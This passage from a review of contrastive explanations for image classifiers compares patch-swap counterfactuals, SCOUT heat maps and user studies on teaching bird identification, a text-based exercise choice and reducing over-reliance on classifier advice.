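where a marks the cells to replace, P rearranges the second picture's cells and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The search tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps, keeps the one that most raises the competing class's probability, and repeats until the label changes. This took 5.3 swaps on average for similar species and 7.4 for random ones. The explanation marks the swapped cells on both pictures.

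The marked cells depended on the competing class, as they should. When Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of the same competing species, the search chose the same first cell in the original picture 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they used a different competing species.

However, swaps do not necessarily show competing evidence. In the husky picture, a search for a swap that changes the label to "wolf" would probably replace the face or collar with part of a wolf and leave the snow alone, because the snow already favours "wolf". The swap would show what the picture lacks for that label rather than what already supports it.

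Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, replace the search with a product of three heat maps:

d = A(target) × [max A(competitor) − A(competitor)] × A(confidence)

Here A(·) is a gradient-based map of the target's probability, the competitor's probability or a confidence score, such as the network's highest probability. A region scores high if it supports the target, gives little support to the competitor and makes the network more confident. Reversing the two classes gives a matching map for an image of the competitor class. On VGG-16, computing these maps was over a thousand times faster than searching for swaps.

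In the husky example, with the highest probability as the confidence score, the face and the collar get nearly equal values. The snow gets exactly zero because the middle factor is always zero where the competitor's evidence is strongest. SCOUT therefore does not show that evidence in the original picture, although its second map shows what distinguishes the competitor in another picture.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

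Goyal and colleagues tested their explanations on 26 machine learning graduate students. In each session, a student practised on nine pictures of two bird species and then classified five more without help. After a mistake in practice, the student was told that the answer was wrong and, depending on the condition, saw a Grad-CAM map, the swapped regions or no explanation. Each student completed 6.2 sessions on average. Test accuracy was 71.1% without explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 78.8% with swaps.

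The advantage of swaps over no explanation had a confidence level of 87%, short of the usual 95%. Their advantage over Grad-CAM had a confidence level of only 51%, so it could easily be due to chance. In a smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with swaps.

Wang and Vasconcelos reported a much larger effect, but for only one pair of species, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler. Learners studied ten pairs of pictures, then classified 20 birds. They averaged 95% when the study pictures were dark outside SCOUT's regions, 60% when they were dark outside random regions, and 77% when the whole pictures were visible. Darkening most of the picture therefore helped only when the right parts stayed visible. The paper does not give the number of learners. None of them saw an ordinary map for a single class, which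 might have marked the same useful parts of the bird.

A larger experiment found a smaller difference between methods. For *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) hired 25 online workers and tested 155 pairs of species. They hid the species' names because a name like "red-headed woodpecker" gives away the answer. Average accuracy was 77.4% with SCOUT, 76.7% with the original swaps, and 80.5% with a new version that favours swaps between matching body parts, such as two beaks.

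Vandenhende and colleagues deliberately chose pictures on which the new version matched parts much better than the other methods did. Learners who saw its explanations scored 82.1%, compared with 62.8% for SCOUT and 64.3% for the original swaps. The selection exaggerates the usual difference, but the result suggests that mismatched parts confuse learners. The experiment cannot show how much contrastive explanations help, because every learner saw one.

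SCOUT's fall from 95% to 77.4% suggests that the warblers were a favourable case for it, although the procedures also differed. More importantly, these experiments measure how well people learn about birds, not how well they understand the classifier. A field guide might teach people the species just as well without showing them when the classifier is likely to fail.

### Learning and preference in a text task

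In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, but with text instead of images. The 628 participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. Most of them received a suggestion from a simulated AI system. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for the suggestion. A contrastive explanation covered only the differences between the suggested exercise and the one that a separate model predicted people would choose by mistake.

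Participants answered five questions without help before the main task and five afterwards. Their average score on the later questions, adjusted for their earlier scores, was 47% with contrastive explanations, 39% with ordinary ones and 32% if they had never had AI help. Contrastive explanations that used a random alternative led to a score of 41%, and the difference from 47% was marginally significant.

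If the choice of alternative matters, the classifier's runner-up may not be the best class to compare with its prediction. A viewer who expected "coyote" may learn little from a map showing why the network chose "husky" over "wolf".

Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants about their experience, whereas the bird experiments measured only test scores. People who received contrastive explanations felt more autonomous than those who received ordinary ones, but they did not feel significantly more competent or enjoy the task significantly more. Participants felt less competent and less autonomous when the contrastive explanation came after their own answer than when it came before. Among participants with AI help, how competent they felt was unrelated to how much they learned, so a preference for one kind of explanation would not show that it teaches better.

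Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so even this experiment did not measure which kind people would choose. Elisha and colleagues argue that users often want to know why an image is one thing and not another, but they test their heat maps by masking pixels rather than by asking users.

### Catching the classifier's mistakes

In the exercise task, contrastive explanations did not make people better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI system was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Across all groups with AI help, participants got 14% of these questions right, compared with 29% for those without it.

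The design may have made the mistakes hard to catch. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the explanation compared it with another wrong answer that the same model of human choices had ranked lower. When an image classifier's first choice is wrong, its second choice may be the correct label, so a contrastive explanation could be more useful there.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, showed people without special training example pictures from several of the classifier's most probable classes, chosen for their similarity to the picture being classified. This reduced over-reliance on the classifier and made people's decisions more accurate, compared with earlier work that showed examples from the top class only. The examples show what the other classes look like, but users still have to work out which parts of the original picture resemble them.

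These results show whether people make the right decision, not whether they can predict the classifier's behaviour. A person might correctly reject "killer whale" because the animal is obviously a shark, without realising that the boat contributed to the classifier's mistake.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing competing evidence. The bird explanations mark distinguishing parts, often with a second picture for comparison. The exercise explanations mention any advantages of the alternative, but they also name it and leave out the reasons both options share. Any of these changes could have improved learning. More recent work, such as Visser and colleagues' experiments and the BiCAM comparison with object outlines, has mostly tested explanations without users.

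A direct test could show two groups the same map of the husky's face and collar, with the snow marked as evidence for wolf in only one group's version. Both groups would then judge whether the network's label was correct and predict how erasing the snow would affect the network's confidence.
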